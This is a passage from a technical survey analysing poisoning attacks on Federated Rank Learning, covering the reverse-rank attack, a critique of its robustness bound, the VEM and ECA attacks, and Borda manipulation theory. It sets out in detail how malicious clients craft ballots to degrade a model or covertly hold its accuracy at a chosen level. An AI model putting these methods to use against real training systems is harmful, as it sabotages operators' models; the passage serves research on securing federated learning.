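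Mozaffari and colleagues nevertheless call the reversed ranking the worst case. They reason that the server sums the places in the clients' rankings, so the strongest attack takes the most away from the good edges. A reversed ranking gives the best edge the fewest points, the second best the next fewest, and so on. They are right by one measure, because no other ballot produces a smaller sum when each edge's points are multiplied by its honest place and the products are added up. But the server uses only the top k% of each layer, and the paper doesn't prove that a ballot with the smallest sum also changes the most selected edges. Gong and colleagues reject the worst-case claim because they found a more damaging way to rank the edges.

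### A bound on losing a good edge

The paper proves a limit on how often an attack can succeed, but only for a majority vote in which each client marks every edge "keep" or "drop". Let n be the number of clients in the round, α the share of them that are malicious, and p the chance that an honest client votes to keep a good edge, meaning one that improves the model.

A malicious client judges the edge on its own data and then votes the opposite way. It therefore votes "keep" with probability 1 − p, in the cases where it mistakes a good edge for a bad one. The expected number of "keep" votes is

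(1 − α)np + αn(1 − p),

and the variance, assuming that the clients vote independently, is np(1 − p). The server drops the edge if the number of "keep" votes is n/2 or lower. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls a given distance below its mean, using only the variance. With one further simplification, it gives

P(good edge dropped) ≤ ½ × √( np(1 − p) / (n(p + α(1 − 2p) − ½))² ).

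The expression p + α(1 − 2p) − ½ equals (p − ½)(1 − 2α), which makes the formula easier to read. For p above ½ and α below ½, the bound becomes

√(p(1 − p)) / (2√n × (p − ½) × (1 − 2α)).

Each malicious client cancels out one honest client on average, which leaves a fraction 1 − 2α of the original majority. With 25 clients, the bound takes these values:

| Chance that an honest client keeps the edge | No malicious clients | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
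|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| 80% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| 60% | 49.0% | 61.2% | 81.6% |

The bound is loose for edges that nearly all honest clients vote to keep. With p at 80% and five malicious clients out of 25, the exact chance of losing the edge under the same assumptions is about 1.5%, compared with a bound of 22.2%. The bound is useless when honest clients are almost evenly split on an edge, since it exceeds 100% at p = 55% with the same share of malicious clients.

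The proof also assumes that malicious clients don't collude, although collusion is part of the attack it is supposed to cover. If the five malicious clients pool their data, recognize the good edge and all vote to drop it, the exact chance of losing it rises from about 1.5% to 3.2%. That is still low, but it applies to one edge in one round, and a layer can have more than a million edges. The bound also doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses when some good edges drop out.

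Mozaffari and colleagues argue that the bound also holds for rank totals, because a full ranking gives more detailed information about each edge and constrains a malicious client more. They give no separate proof, although the two rules can select different edges. In the paper's example, two of the three clients would keep edge 4, so a majority vote keeps it, but the rank totals drop it.

### What the attack did in experiments

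The experiments used three image datasets. MNIST and CIFAR10 were each divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated clients, with a random mix of classes for each client. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, and each of its 3,400 clients had one person's handwriting. The table shows the final model's percentage accuracy, averaged over all the clients' own test images.

| Dataset | Malicious share | FRL | Sparse FRL | Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean | FedAvg |
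|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| | 10% | 98.8 | 97.0 | 98.6 | 95.1 | 10.0 |
| | 20% | 98.7 | 95.1 | 97.9 | 87.6 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 0% | 85.3 | 77.6 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| | 10% | 79.0 | 41.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 10.0 |
| | 20% | 69.5 | 39.7 | 25.6 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 84.2 | 75.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| | 10% | 83.0 | 70.5 | 80.9 | 72.7 | 6.3 |
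| | 20% | 65.8 | 60.4 | 23.7 | 56.2 | 6.3 |

Robust aggregation rules for ordinary federated learning include Multi-Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the rest, and trimmed mean, which removes the most extreme values before averaging. Under attack, FRL did better than both on every dataset, most clearly on CIFAR10. But its accuracy on FEMNIST still fell by about one percentage point when 10% of clients were malicious, and by more than 18 points when 20% were.

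The columns show results under different attacks. Mozaffari and colleagues tested FRL against the reverse-rank attack, but tested Multi-Krum and trimmed mean against an attack that searches for the largest harmful change the rule would still accept. FRL's lead therefore depends on the claim that reversal is the worst an attacker can do to it. If a stronger attack on FRL exists, the table compares FRL under a weak attack with the other two rules under strong ones. In another respect, the comparison favoured Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, because the server was told the exact share of malicious clients.

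The results also depend on training settings. In the later revision of the 2021 paper, Mozaffari and colleagues tested FRL on CIFAR10 with 10% of clients malicious, and its results ranged from 73.5% to 83.1% depending on the learning rate. The 79.0% in the table is near the middle of that range. Even FRL's worst result was well above the best results for Multi-Krum (58.8%) and trimmed mean (56.3%) at any setting, so the choice of settings does not explain FRL's lead against these attacks.

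Gong and colleagues repeated the attack with 20% of clients malicious. They measured attack impact, the accuracy lost as a percentage of the accuracy without the attack, and found 14.4% on CIFAR10 and 0.6% on MNIST. The original results correspond to impacts of 18.5% on CIFAR10, where accuracy fell from 85.3% to 69.5%, and 0.1% on MNIST. The numbers shouldn't match exactly, because Gong and colleagues ran only 500 rounds, compared with 2,000 in the original experiments, and spread the data evenly among the clients. Still, both teams found moderate damage on CIFAR10 and almost none on MNIST. Gong and colleagues also found impacts of 9.6% on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 14.7% on EMNIST (handwritten characters).

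### The weaker sparse version

In sparse FRL, each client sends only the top part of its ranking, and the server gives every other edge 0 points. Sending the top half, as in the table, cuts a client's upload on CIFAR10 from 13.1 to 6.5 megabytes. It also lowers accuracy by 7.7 percentage points without an attack. When 10% of clients are malicious, accuracy falls by another 35.9 points, compared with 6.3 for full FRL. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that malicious clients have more influence over the joint ranking when half of the information is missing.

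When clients sent only their top 10% and there was no attack, sparse FRL's accuracy was 89.5% on MNIST, 59.2% on FEMNIST and 27.5% on CIFAR10. These results, from the paper itself, don't support its claim that sparse FRL performs very close to the full version even at 10%.

### From preprint to conference paper

Mozaffari and colleagues published the 2023 version at the USENIX Security conference. It keeps the attack, the bound and the table's accuracy figures for FRL from the 2021 text. It adds the comparison with clients that send raw scores, the detail about drawing 25 malicious clients, and tests on larger networks. On CIFAR10, a ResNet-34 with 21 million edges reached 90.2% with FRL and 91.4% with FedAvg. These tests show that FRL can train larger networks, but they included no attack, so they don't show whether it can protect them.

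The conference version leaves out the table of training settings and a proof from the preprint's later revision. That proof was meant to extend the result on swapping edges from a single network to FRL, by showing that a swap in the joint ranking lowers the clients' average loss. It assumes that the edge with the higher rank total also has the higher sum of scores, which can be false because a ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. Without this proof, a round of honest voting isn't guaranteed to improve the model, though the accuracy without an attack suggests that it usually does.

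The most useful addition for judging FRL's security is a set of tests with backdoor attacks, a form of targeted poisoning that makes the model misclassify images with a particular feature. In one test, the attackers tried to make the model label pictures with a striped wall in the background as birds. Training started from a model with 80% accuracy and ran for another 1,000 rounds. Mozaffari and colleagues did not let the attackers scale up their updates under FedAvg, because scaling is impossible in FRL.

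When 2% of clients were malicious, the backdoor worked on 49.2% of the test images under FRL and 82.7% under FedAvg, averaged over the rounds. When 10% were malicious, it worked on 91.2% under FRL and 95.7% under FedAvg. In the reverse-rank attack, the same 10% share lowered FRL's overall accuracy on CIFAR10 by only 6.3 percentage points. FRL's limit on each client's influence was thus much less effective against a targeted attack, in which malicious clients trained their rankings to produce a specific change in the model.

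## Why attacking only the edges near the boundary works better

As the earlier example with a malicious fourth client illustrated, most of the points on a reversed ballot go to edges too far below the boundary to cross it. A little algebra shows how much weaker a reversed ballot is than one aimed at the boundary.

### What reversal does to the gaps

Suppose U clients vote in a round and m of them are malicious, so the malicious share is α = m/U. The honest clients all submit the same ranking of n edges, with place 1 for the worst edge and place n for the best. An edge in place r gets r points from each honest client and n + 1 − r from each reversed ballot. Its rank total is

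(U − m)r + m(n + 1 − r) = (U − 2m)r + m(n + 1).

The last term is the same for every edge, so it cancels when the server compares two of them. Edges d places apart end up (U − 2m)d points apart, compared with Ud if every client had voted honestly. Reversal therefore multiplies every gap by 1 − 2α. With a malicious share of 20%, the gaps shrink to 60% of their size. The order stays the same for any malicious share below one half.

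Take six edges, numbered from best to worst, of which the server keeps three. Four honest clients submit identical rankings, and one malicious client chooses between two ballots:

| Edge | Honest total | Reversed ballot | New total | Targeted ballot | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 25 | 5 | 29 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 17 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 18 |
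| 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The reversed ballot leaves edges 1, 2 and 3 on top. The targeted ballot puts edge 3 last and edge 4 first, which is just enough to swap them.

Reversed ballots shift two edges relative to each other by m points for each place that separates them, so the neighbours at the boundary shift by only m points. Targeted ballots can rank one of those neighbours first and the other last, which shifts them by m(n − 1) points. In the example, where the gap is 4 points, the targeted shift is 5 points instead of 1. In a layer of 288 edges, the smallest in the MNIST network of Mozaffari and colleagues, the targeted shift is 287 times the shift from reversal.

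If the honest clients agree completely, the two neighbours start U − m points apart. Targeted ballots swap them when m(n − 1) is larger than U − m, which means α is above 1/n. Reversed ballots need α above one half to do the same. A single malicious client using a targeted ballot can thus overrule up to n − 2 honest clients who all rank two neighbouring edges the same way. That is four clients in the example and 286 in the layer of 288 edges.

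Reversal works better when the honest clients disagree, because disagreement brings their totals closer together. If m malicious clients submit the exact reverse of the honest joint ranking, they swap any two edges whose honest totals differ by fewer than m points for each place between them. If 20 honest clients ranked a large layer independently and at random, totals near the middle would differ by only about 3.2 points per place, so five reversed ballots would reverse the order there. Clients in FRL disagree far less than that, because they all start from the server's ranking and train on their own data for only a few passes before they vote.

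### Losing an edge that every honest client wants

All four honest clients in the example have edge 3 in their top half. In a keep-or-drop vote, it would receive at least four votes out of five, and the malicious client could not get it dropped. This is consistent with the robustness bound of Mozaffari and colleagues. If every honest client is certain to keep a good edge, the bound on the chance of losing it is zero for any malicious share below one half. But FRL's server adds up each edge's places in the clients' rankings instead of counting votes, and it drops edge 3.

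The bound therefore doesn't apply to the vote FRL uses. In one respect, a full ranking gives a malicious client more freedom than a keep-or-drop mark, because the client can put n − 1 points between two edges that each honest client separates by one.

Swapping one edge would hardly matter in a real network, but malicious clients can swap many edges with the same ballots. Suppose 20 honest clients agree on the ranking of 100 edges, the server keeps the best 50, and five malicious clients all submit the same ballot. They put the twelve selected edges nearest the boundary, in honest places 51 to 62, in places 48, 44, 40 and so on down to 4. They put the twelve unselected edges nearest the boundary, in honest places 50 down to 39, in places 53, 57, 61 and so on up to 97. Each of the twelve selected edges then has 1,260 points, and each of the twelve unselected ones has 1,265. Wherever the other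 76 edges go on the ballot, the server replaces twelve of its 50 edges, or 24%. If the same five clients reversed the whole ranking instead, the server would not replace any edges.

Twelve is also the most edges the malicious clients can replace. To replace a thirteenth, they would have to close a gap of at least 500 points, but they can shift two edges relative to each other by at most 5 × 99 = 495 points.

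### Which edges are vulnerable

Gong and colleagues built an attack on this weakness, which they call Vulnerable Edge Manipulation (VEM). The malicious clients estimate which edges they could move across the boundary and change only those edges' places. For the first step, the paper's Theorem 1 gives a range of honest totals. Let s be the lowest honest total among the selected edges and t the highest among the unselected ones. A vulnerable edge has an honest total w with

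t − m(n − 1) < w < s + m(n − 1).

In one round, the malicious clients can shift one edge relative to another by at most m(n − 1). An edge outside the range therefore cannot cross the boundary in that round, whatever they submit.

Gong and colleagues correctly call this a necessary condition, but the six-edge example shows that it isn't sufficient. The budget is 5, s is 16 and t is 12, so the range runs from 7 to 21 and includes edges 2, 3, 4 and 5. But edge 2 has at least 21 points on any ballot, and the best unselected edge can reach only 18. Edge 5 can reach at most 14, which is below edge 3's minimum of 17. So only edges 3 and 4 can move into or out of the selection.

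The range is too wide here because the proof compares a selected edge with the weakest other selected edge, but an edge leaves the selected set only if it falls below one that was outside the set. Replacing s with t in the upper limit, and t with s in the lower one, would correct this and leave only edges 3 and 4 in the range. The correction matters little in a large layer, where the boundary gap is tiny compared with the budget.

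A more important limitation is that vulnerable edges need the same extreme places on the ballot. In the example with 100 edges, Theorem 1 marks the 50 edges in honest places 26 to 75 as vulnerable. The malicious clients could push out the edge in place 74, but they would have to use most of the ballot to hold up the 23 selected edges below it. At most twelve edges on each side can cross the selection boundary at the same time.

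Chen and colleagues, whose own attack holds a model at a chosen accuracy, later gave a narrower range. They calculate how far the malicious clients can move an edge, treating the boundary as fixed. For the 100 edges, their formula gives places 38 to 62, almost exactly the group that can cross the boundary at once.

Even so, the range is wide in practice. By Theorem 1, one malicious client among 25 could reach 11% of the edges on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR10. If 40% of clients are malicious, every edge is vulnerable.

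Those percentages also indicate how closely the honest clients agree. If 24 honest clients agreed completely, the range for one malicious client would cover about 8% of a layer. Coverage of 10–11% means that the honest totals differ by about 18 to 20 points per place in the ranking, compared with 24 under complete agreement. At that level of agreement, five exactly reversed ballots should change almost nothing. This fits the reverse-rank attack's impact of 0.6% on MNIST but not its 14.4% on CIFAR10. Some of the damage on CIFAR10 may come from the attackers' errors in estimating the honest ranking. If their estimate puts two neighbouring edges many places apart, a reversed ballot also separates those edges by many places.

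### Estimating the honest totals

To apply the theorem, the malicious clients need the honest clients' totals, which they can't see. Gong and colleagues use two estimates. One sums the malicious clients' own honest rankings, as the reverse-rank attack does, and scales the result to the number of honest clients. With five malicious clients and 20 honest ones, they multiply the sum by four.

The other estimate uses the previous round. The attackers act as if all 25 clients had submitted the ranking the server sent out, then subtract their own ballots. This reconstruction of the totals is crude, but an honest client's new ranking stays close to the one it received, so last round's result predicts this round's votes well.

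When the clients had similar data, both methods found more than 98% of the truly vulnerable edges. When the data were uneven, the estimate from the previous round still found more than 95%. Both methods need to predict only the sum of the clients' votes, not each vote, and many individual differences cancel out in the sum.

### How hard it is to find the best ballots

Once the attackers know the totals, they have to decide how to vote. Election researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a coalition knows everyone else's votes in a Borda count and wants a particular candidate to win. A single manipulator can work out the answer quickly. For two, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time when there are many candidates. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved this in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, at about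 the same time as Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger's proof needs only three honest votes. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) still described the case of more than two manipulators as open.

The hardness gives little protection, because a simple method called REVERSE never needs more than one manipulator beyond the minimum. It builds the coalition's ballots one at a time, putting the favourite first on each and the other candidates in reverse order of their current scores.

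For example, suppose four candidates have 3, 4, 5 and 0 points, each ballot gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last, and the coalition wants the candidate with 0 points to win. REVERSE needs three ballots. Two are enough if the manipulators divide the points so that all four candidates tie at 6, because researchers usually assume that ties go to the coalition's candidate.

In tests by Davies and colleagues on about 32,500 random elections with up to 128 candidates, REVERSE found the smallest possible coalition in 75% of cases, and a new method, Average Fit, found it in 99%. Average Fit constructs all the ballots together, giving each rival the largest score that still leaves it behind the favourite.

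Davies and colleagues also prove that the coalition can ignore the individual ballots at first. With five manipulators, there are five copies of each place. The coalition can divide these among the candidates in any way that gives each candidate five, then rearrange them into five valid rankings. Betzler and colleagues conclude that their hardness result has little bearing on whether manipulation is feasible in practice, because the elections they constructed for the proof are so unusual.

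REVERSE is designed to make one candidate win, so it has to hold down all the others, especially the leaders. An edge in FRL only has to reach the top k, so REVERSE does not support using the reverse-rank attack there. In the six-edge example, REVERSE would promote edge 4 by giving it 6 points and edges 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 the remaining 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Edge 3 would then beat edge 4 by 19 points to 18, and the attack would fail. The targeted ballot succeeds because it gives high places to edges 1 and 2, which were going to be selected anyway, and so leaves the lowest place for edge 3.

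### How VEM chooses its ballots

VEM starts from each malicious client's honest ranking and reorders only the edges in the vulnerable range, leaving the others in place. It looks for the reordering that maximizes the Euclidean distance between the vulnerable edges' rank totals before and after the attack.

The search has to deal with the fact that rankings change in jumps, whereas the usual optimization methods for neural networks need quantities they can adjust gradually. One can write an exchange of places as a grid of zeros and ones, with a single one in each row and each column. VEM replaces it with a grid of fractions in which every row and column adds up to 1, so that an edge can be, for instance, 70% in one place and 30% in another. The technique, called Gumbel-Sinkhorn, has these steps:

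1. Start with a grid of arbitrary numbers and turn them into positive ones with the exponential function.
2. Rescale the rows to add up to 1, then the columns, and repeat. VEM does this 50 times.
3. Calculate how far the resulting mixture of places would move the totals, and adjust the original numbers to move them further. VEM makes 50 such adjustments.
4. Convert the final fractions into a real ranking with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment.

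A setting called the temperature controls how close the fractions come to zeros and ones. At a low temperature, the grid is already nearly a valid exchange.

The grid has a row and a column for every vulnerable edge. For a layer of 2.4 million edges, half of them vulnerable, it would have more than a trillion entries for each malicious client. An attack on a network of that size would presumably need a shortcut.

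VEM never gives the vulnerable edges the extreme places held by edges outside the range, because they only exchange places with one another. This limits how far the attackers can shift them. Among the 100 edges in the earlier example, the vulnerable ones hold places 26 to 75, so five clients can shift two of them relative to each other by at most 245 points instead of 495. The clients could then replace at most six selected edges, half as many as with the whole ballot.

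### Results against plain FRL

Gong and colleagues compared VEM with the reverse-rank attack and five others. The table shows attack impact on FRL without any additional defence, when 20% of clients were malicious. (How VEM fares when the server also tries to filter out malicious clients belongs with the methods for choosing trusted clients.)

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Reverse-rank impact | Highest impact among the other five | VEM impact | Accuracy left under VEM |
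|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.63% | 0.64% | 3.68% | 55.80% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 85.30% | 14.42% | 49.62% | 71.65% | 24.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 81.08% | 9.63% | 31.22% | 50.77% | 39.9% |
| EMNIST | 78.08% | 14.69% | 14.24% | 55.90% | 34.4% |

VEM did the most damage on every dataset. On MNIST, where reversal had almost no effect, VEM removed more than half of the accuracy.

Reversal was the strongest of the older attacks only on EMNIST. On FashionMNIST, the other five all did more damage. On CIFAR10, the strongest older attack had an advantage, because Gong and colleagues let it see all the honest updates. But adding random noise to the malicious clients' edge scores required no such knowledge and still had an impact of 47.25%, more than three times that of reversal. Noise moves neighbouring edges by different amounts, which reversal hardly does. That can't fully explain the results,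 though, because on EMNIST the same noise had an impact of only 3.16%.

VEM remained effective with fewer malicious clients. When 10% of clients were malicious, its impact was 64.5% on CIFAR10, 39.1% on FashionMNIST and 95.7% on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records. The number of clients in the pool and the fraction the server selected each round made almost no difference.

The damage increased when the honest clients' data were less alike. The likelier reason is that more edges then fall within a vulnerable range of about the same width. Gong and colleagues instead argue that disagreement widens the range by lowering t and raising s, but it should raise t and lower s, since it pulls all the totals towards the middle.

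Swapping edges near the boundary seems to do so much harm because it changes more of the selection, even though honest clients consider those edges almost equally useful. The reverse-rank attack was designed to replace the best edges with the worst, but it can't reach the best ones. On MNIST, VEM changed about 30% of the selected edges. The other attacks changed fewer than 20% and had an impact of at most 3.7%, so the damage seems to rise steeply once enough edges have changed.

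Repeating the attack also matters, because honest clients begin each round from the ranking the previous attack helped produce and have little time to repair it before the next. When the malicious clients attacked in only 20% of rounds, VEM's impact on MNIST fell to 15.3%. Attacking only 20% of the layers reduced the impact to 10%.

### What the optimizer contributes

Gong and colleagues credit VEM's success to both of its parts, the focus on vulnerable edges and the optimization. To separate them, they tested each part alone on MNIST. "Optimize-all" runs the optimizer on every edge in the layer. "Reverse-vulnerable" finds the vulnerable edges and simply reverses their order. Together with the full reversal and VEM itself, this gives four attacks on plain FRL:

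| Edges changed | Simple reversal | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| All edges | 0.64% | 23.96% |
| Vulnerable edges only | 24.79% | 55.80% |

At first sight, the two parts contribute about equally. However, the optimizer's stated goal gives it no reason to do better than reversal.

Let W be the list of the malicious clients' combined totals for the vulnerable edges before the attack, and W′ the list afterwards. The squared distance between them is

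|W|² + |W′|² − 2(W · W′),

where W · W′ is the sum of the products of each edge's old and new totals. The attack can't change |W|². By the rearrangement inequality, a sum of products of two lists is smallest when the lists are in opposite orders and largest when they are in the same order. W · W′ is therefore smallest when every malicious client assigns its places in the reverse order of W. All the malicious ballots then rank the vulnerable edges in the same order as one another, which also makes |W′|² as large as possible. So reversal inside the vulnerable range achieves the greatest possible distance, and a perfect optimizer would find it.

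The problem appears in the paper's opening illustration, which has six edges, two honest clients who agree and one malicious client. The honest totals are 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and by Theorem 1 all six edges are vulnerable. An attacker following VEM's stated objective would therefore reverse the full ranking, but Gong and colleagues use the same illustration to show that attack failing. A targeted ballot succeeds there, even though it changes the totals by less.

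The same reasoning applies to optimize-all. Gong and colleagues remark that it tends to move the lowest-ranked edges to the top and so behaves much like the reverse-rank attack. Yet its impact was 23.96%, compared with 0.64% for the reverse-rank attack.

The algebra also doesn't explain why reversing only the vulnerable edges should beat reversing all of them. Both attacks reverse the vulnerable edges and keep the same number of places between any two of them, so these edges end up in the same relative order under both. Edges outside the range can't cross the boundary in either case. If the malicious clients reverse the same joint ranking, the server therefore selects the same edges under both attacks. In the first six-edge example, edges 2 to 5 finish with 22, 19, 16 and 13 points either way.

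In theory, then, all four attacks should do about as much damage as full reversal, which is very little on MNIST. They didn't, so the ballots in the experiments must have differed from exact reversals. The optimizer probably didn't reach the best solution. Chen and colleagues describe its results as uncertain, so they build their own ballots by fixed rules. Reverse-vulnerable may also have been inexact, for example if each client reversed its own ranking within a range estimated from other data.

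Such errors could help the attack. If the five malicious clients in the example with 100 edges shuffled the 50 vulnerable edges at random and all submitted the same result, two neighbours would end up 17 places apart on average. That would shift them by 85 points relative to each other, compared with an honest gap of 20. Exact reversal would shift them by only 5, so an imperfect reversal could do much more damage than a perfect one. The experiment didn't include a shared random shuffle of the vulnerable edges, which would show whether the optimizer adds anything beyond this effect.

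## Holding a selection at a level the attacker chooses

The Edge Control Attack (ECA), which Chen and colleagues published at the Web Conference 2026, tries to hold a model trained with FRL at an accuracy the attacker chooses, such as 75%. VEM instead pushes accuracy down as far as it can, and an operator who sees accuracy collapse will look for a cause. An attacker with a competing product might prefer a model that trains normally and then levels off a few points below what it could have reached. In the paper's example, companies use machine learning to bid for advertising space, and one of them plants malicious clients in a rival's federated system so that the rival's model ends up slightly worse than the attacker's.

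### Steering accuracy in ordinary federated learning

The idea of a target accuracy comes from ordinary federated learning. *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called FMPA. The attackers predict the next shared model from its earlier versions and train a copy of it until the copy's accuracy falls to the target. They calculate which malicious updates would make the server's average equal to that copy. Because honest clients' updates move the average away from this copy, the attackers must multiply their correction by the ratio of all clients to malicious ones, which is five when 20% are malicious. In tests on CIFAR10 with nine server rules and planned accuracy drops of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the actual drop was within 1% of the plan in 22 of 27 cases.

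Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, borrowed a method from control engineering. In each round, the attackers measure how far the shared model is from a reference model with the target accuracy, and send updates that push it closer. In a test on CIFAR10 with plain averaging, 10% malicious clients and a target accuracy of 60%, the model ended at 59.76%, compared with 53.19% under FMPA.

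Neither method works in FRL, because a client can't multiply a ranking by five. (Leo Yu Zhang is an author of both papers and of those on VEM and ECA, so most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers.)

### Returning to a saved selection

FRL's fixed weights make control easier for the attacker. The mask alone determines the model, so if the mask stops changing, the accuracy does too.

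In Chen and colleagues' attack, the malicious clients wait until the model first reaches the target accuracy and save the server's ranking from that round. If a later ranking comes closer to the target, they save that one instead. From then on, they build their ballots in two stages.

In the first stage, the malicious clients estimate the honest clients' joint ranking and compare its selected edges with the saved selection. If the honest clients have added an edge since then, the malicious clients put it at the bottom of their ballots. If the honest clients have dropped an edge, the malicious clients put it at the top. The paper calls the added edges "ascending" and the dropped edges "descending", after the direction in which the honest clients are moving them, which is opposite to the direction in which the attack moves them.

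By default, the estimate is the server's ranking from the previous round. If that round ended with the saved selection intact, the first stage has nothing to correct. The first stage therefore serves to repair the selection, and the second stage is mainly responsible for keeping it in place.

### Reversing each side of the boundary

In the second stage, the malicious clients separately reverse the order of the selected edges and the order of the unselected edges. The edges from the first stage keep their extreme places. This moves the weakest selected edge to the top of the ballot and the strongest unselected edge to the bottom.

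Take the six edges from before, with four honest clients who agree and a server that keeps three edges. The table compares this ballot with a full reversal:

| Edge | Honest total | Whole list reversed | New total | Each side reversed | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 | 19 | 6 | 22 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 13 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
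| 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

As before, reversing the whole list shrinks every gap from 5 points to 3. Reversing each side separately also shrinks the gaps within each side to 3 points, but it widens the boundary gap, between edges 3 and 4, to 9.

Suppose honest clients start ranking edge 4 above edge 3. Each client that swaps the two changes the gap between their totals by 2 points. If the fifth client votes honestly for edge 3, three others have to switch before edge 4 replaces it. If the fifth client reverses the whole list, two switches are enough. But if it reverses each side separately, all four honest clients can switch and edge 3 still wins by 18 points to 17.

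With U clients, m of them malicious, and n edges, the boundary gap after this reversal is

(U − m) + m(n − 1),

provided that the honest clients agree. No other set of malicious ballots could make it wider, since m(n − 1) is the most they can shift two edges relative to each other. In a layer of 288 edges with five malicious clients out of 25, the gap grows from 25 points to 1,455. To close it, the 20 honest clients would have to rank the selected edge about 72 places below its unselected neighbour on average, a quarter of the length of the layer.

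The honest clients would also have to do so in a single round. The server sends out only the ranking, so the malicious clients have to recreate the gap each round, but the honest clients can't build on their progress either. An edge the honest clients favour can rise to the top of the unselected half, but in the next round the malicious clients put it at the bottom of their ballots again. Honest clients train for only a few passes between votes, so they seldom move an edge by a quarter of a layer in one round.

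The gap is narrower around edges that the honest clients have already moved across the boundary, because the malicious clients use some of their points to move those edges back.

### How far an edge can be from the boundary

Chen and colleagues calculate which edges the malicious clients can bring back in one round. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the honest clients agree completely, so an edge in place r (counted from the worst, starting at 0) gets r points from each of them. Let b be the boundary's place and α the malicious share. The proof treats the boundary as fixed, with a total of U × b points.

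To push an edge out, the malicious clients give it 0 points. It falls below the boundary if

(1 − α)U × r < U × b.

To pull an edge in, each malicious client gives it n − 1 points, which is enough if

(1 − α)U × r + αU(n − 1) ≥ U × b.

Dividing by U and solving for r gives the range of places that the attackers can control:

(b − α(n − 1)) / (1 − α) ≤ r < b / (1 − α).

The paper replaces b/n with the share of edges the server keeps. This is correct when the server keeps half the edges, as in all the main experiments. If it keeps any other share, b/n should be replaced with the share left out, because positions are counted up from the worst edge.

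With half the edges kept and a malicious share of 20%, the lower limit is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 37.5% of the way up the ranking, and the upper limit is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. The attackers can therefore move a quarter of the edges, and can move nearly all of that quarter in the same round, as in the earlier example with 100 edges. For a malicious share α, the range covers α/(1 − α) of the layer, which reaches 100% when half of the clients are malicious.

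With one malicious client among 25 (4%), the formula gives about 4% of the edges. Gong and colleagues measured 10–11% at the same share. Most of the difference comes from the definitions. Lemma 1 compares an edge with a boundary that stays in the middle of the ballot, so a malicious client can move the edge by only half a ballot in either direction. Gong and colleagues' range allows a full ballot in either direction, which doubles the coverage to about 8%. The rest arises because real totals cluster near the boundary when honest clients disagree, rather than being evenly spaced, so Lemma 1 slightly understates what attackers can do in a real layer.

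The paper's Theorem 1 estimates the chance that an edge in need of correction lies within the range from Lemma 1. It assumes that the positions of such edges follow a bell curve centred on the boundary and, like the lemma, that the totals are evenly spaced. The chance depends on the curve's width. If the standard deviation is 5% of the layer, the chance is 40% with a malicious share of 5%, 73% with a share of 10% and 99% with a share of 20%. The bell curve is a reasonable assumption, since the edges in the experiments clustered around the boundary. Chen and colleagues also tested the prediction on layers of a thousand to a million edges, with 20 trials each, and the observed success rates were mostly higher than predicted.

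They call this chance the attack's success rate, but it applies to a single edge. If 1,000 edges needed correcting and each had a 99% chance of being in range, about ten would be out of range. A few uncorrected edges would probably make little difference to the accuracy.

### How closely the attack held the target

The main experiments simulated 1,000 clients with unevenly divided data, and the server drew 25 clients per round. Of all clients, 20% were malicious, and the attack ran for 500 rounds after the model had reached the target accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested three image datasets, three targets for each, and nine server rules, including plain FRL without a filter. The control error, which is the difference between the model's accuracy and the target, averaged 0.224 percentage points.

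For comparison, they devised a baseline in which the malicious clients submit random rankings whenever accuracy is above the target and stop attacking when it falls below. These are the control errors on plain FRL:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Target | Random rankings | ECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 83.85% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| | | 75% | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| | | 80% | 0.34 | 0.00 |
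| EMNIST | 86.69% | 70% | 9.13 | 0.47 |
| | | 75% | 4.23 | 0.29 |
| | | 80% | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.35% | 75% | 9.90 | 0.40 |
| | | 80% | 4.91 | 0.33 |
| | | 85% | 0.49 | 0.01 |

ECA came closer to the target than the baseline in every row, but the baseline is weak. Its errors suggest that the model's accuracy stayed at about 79% on EMNIST and about 85% on FashionMNIST whatever the target, apparently because random rankings couldn't pull it any lower. On CIFAR10, where Gong and colleagues had also found that noise does a lot of damage, the baseline came within 1 point of all three targets. At lower targets of 40%, 50% and 60%, it missed by 1.7 to 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for ECA.

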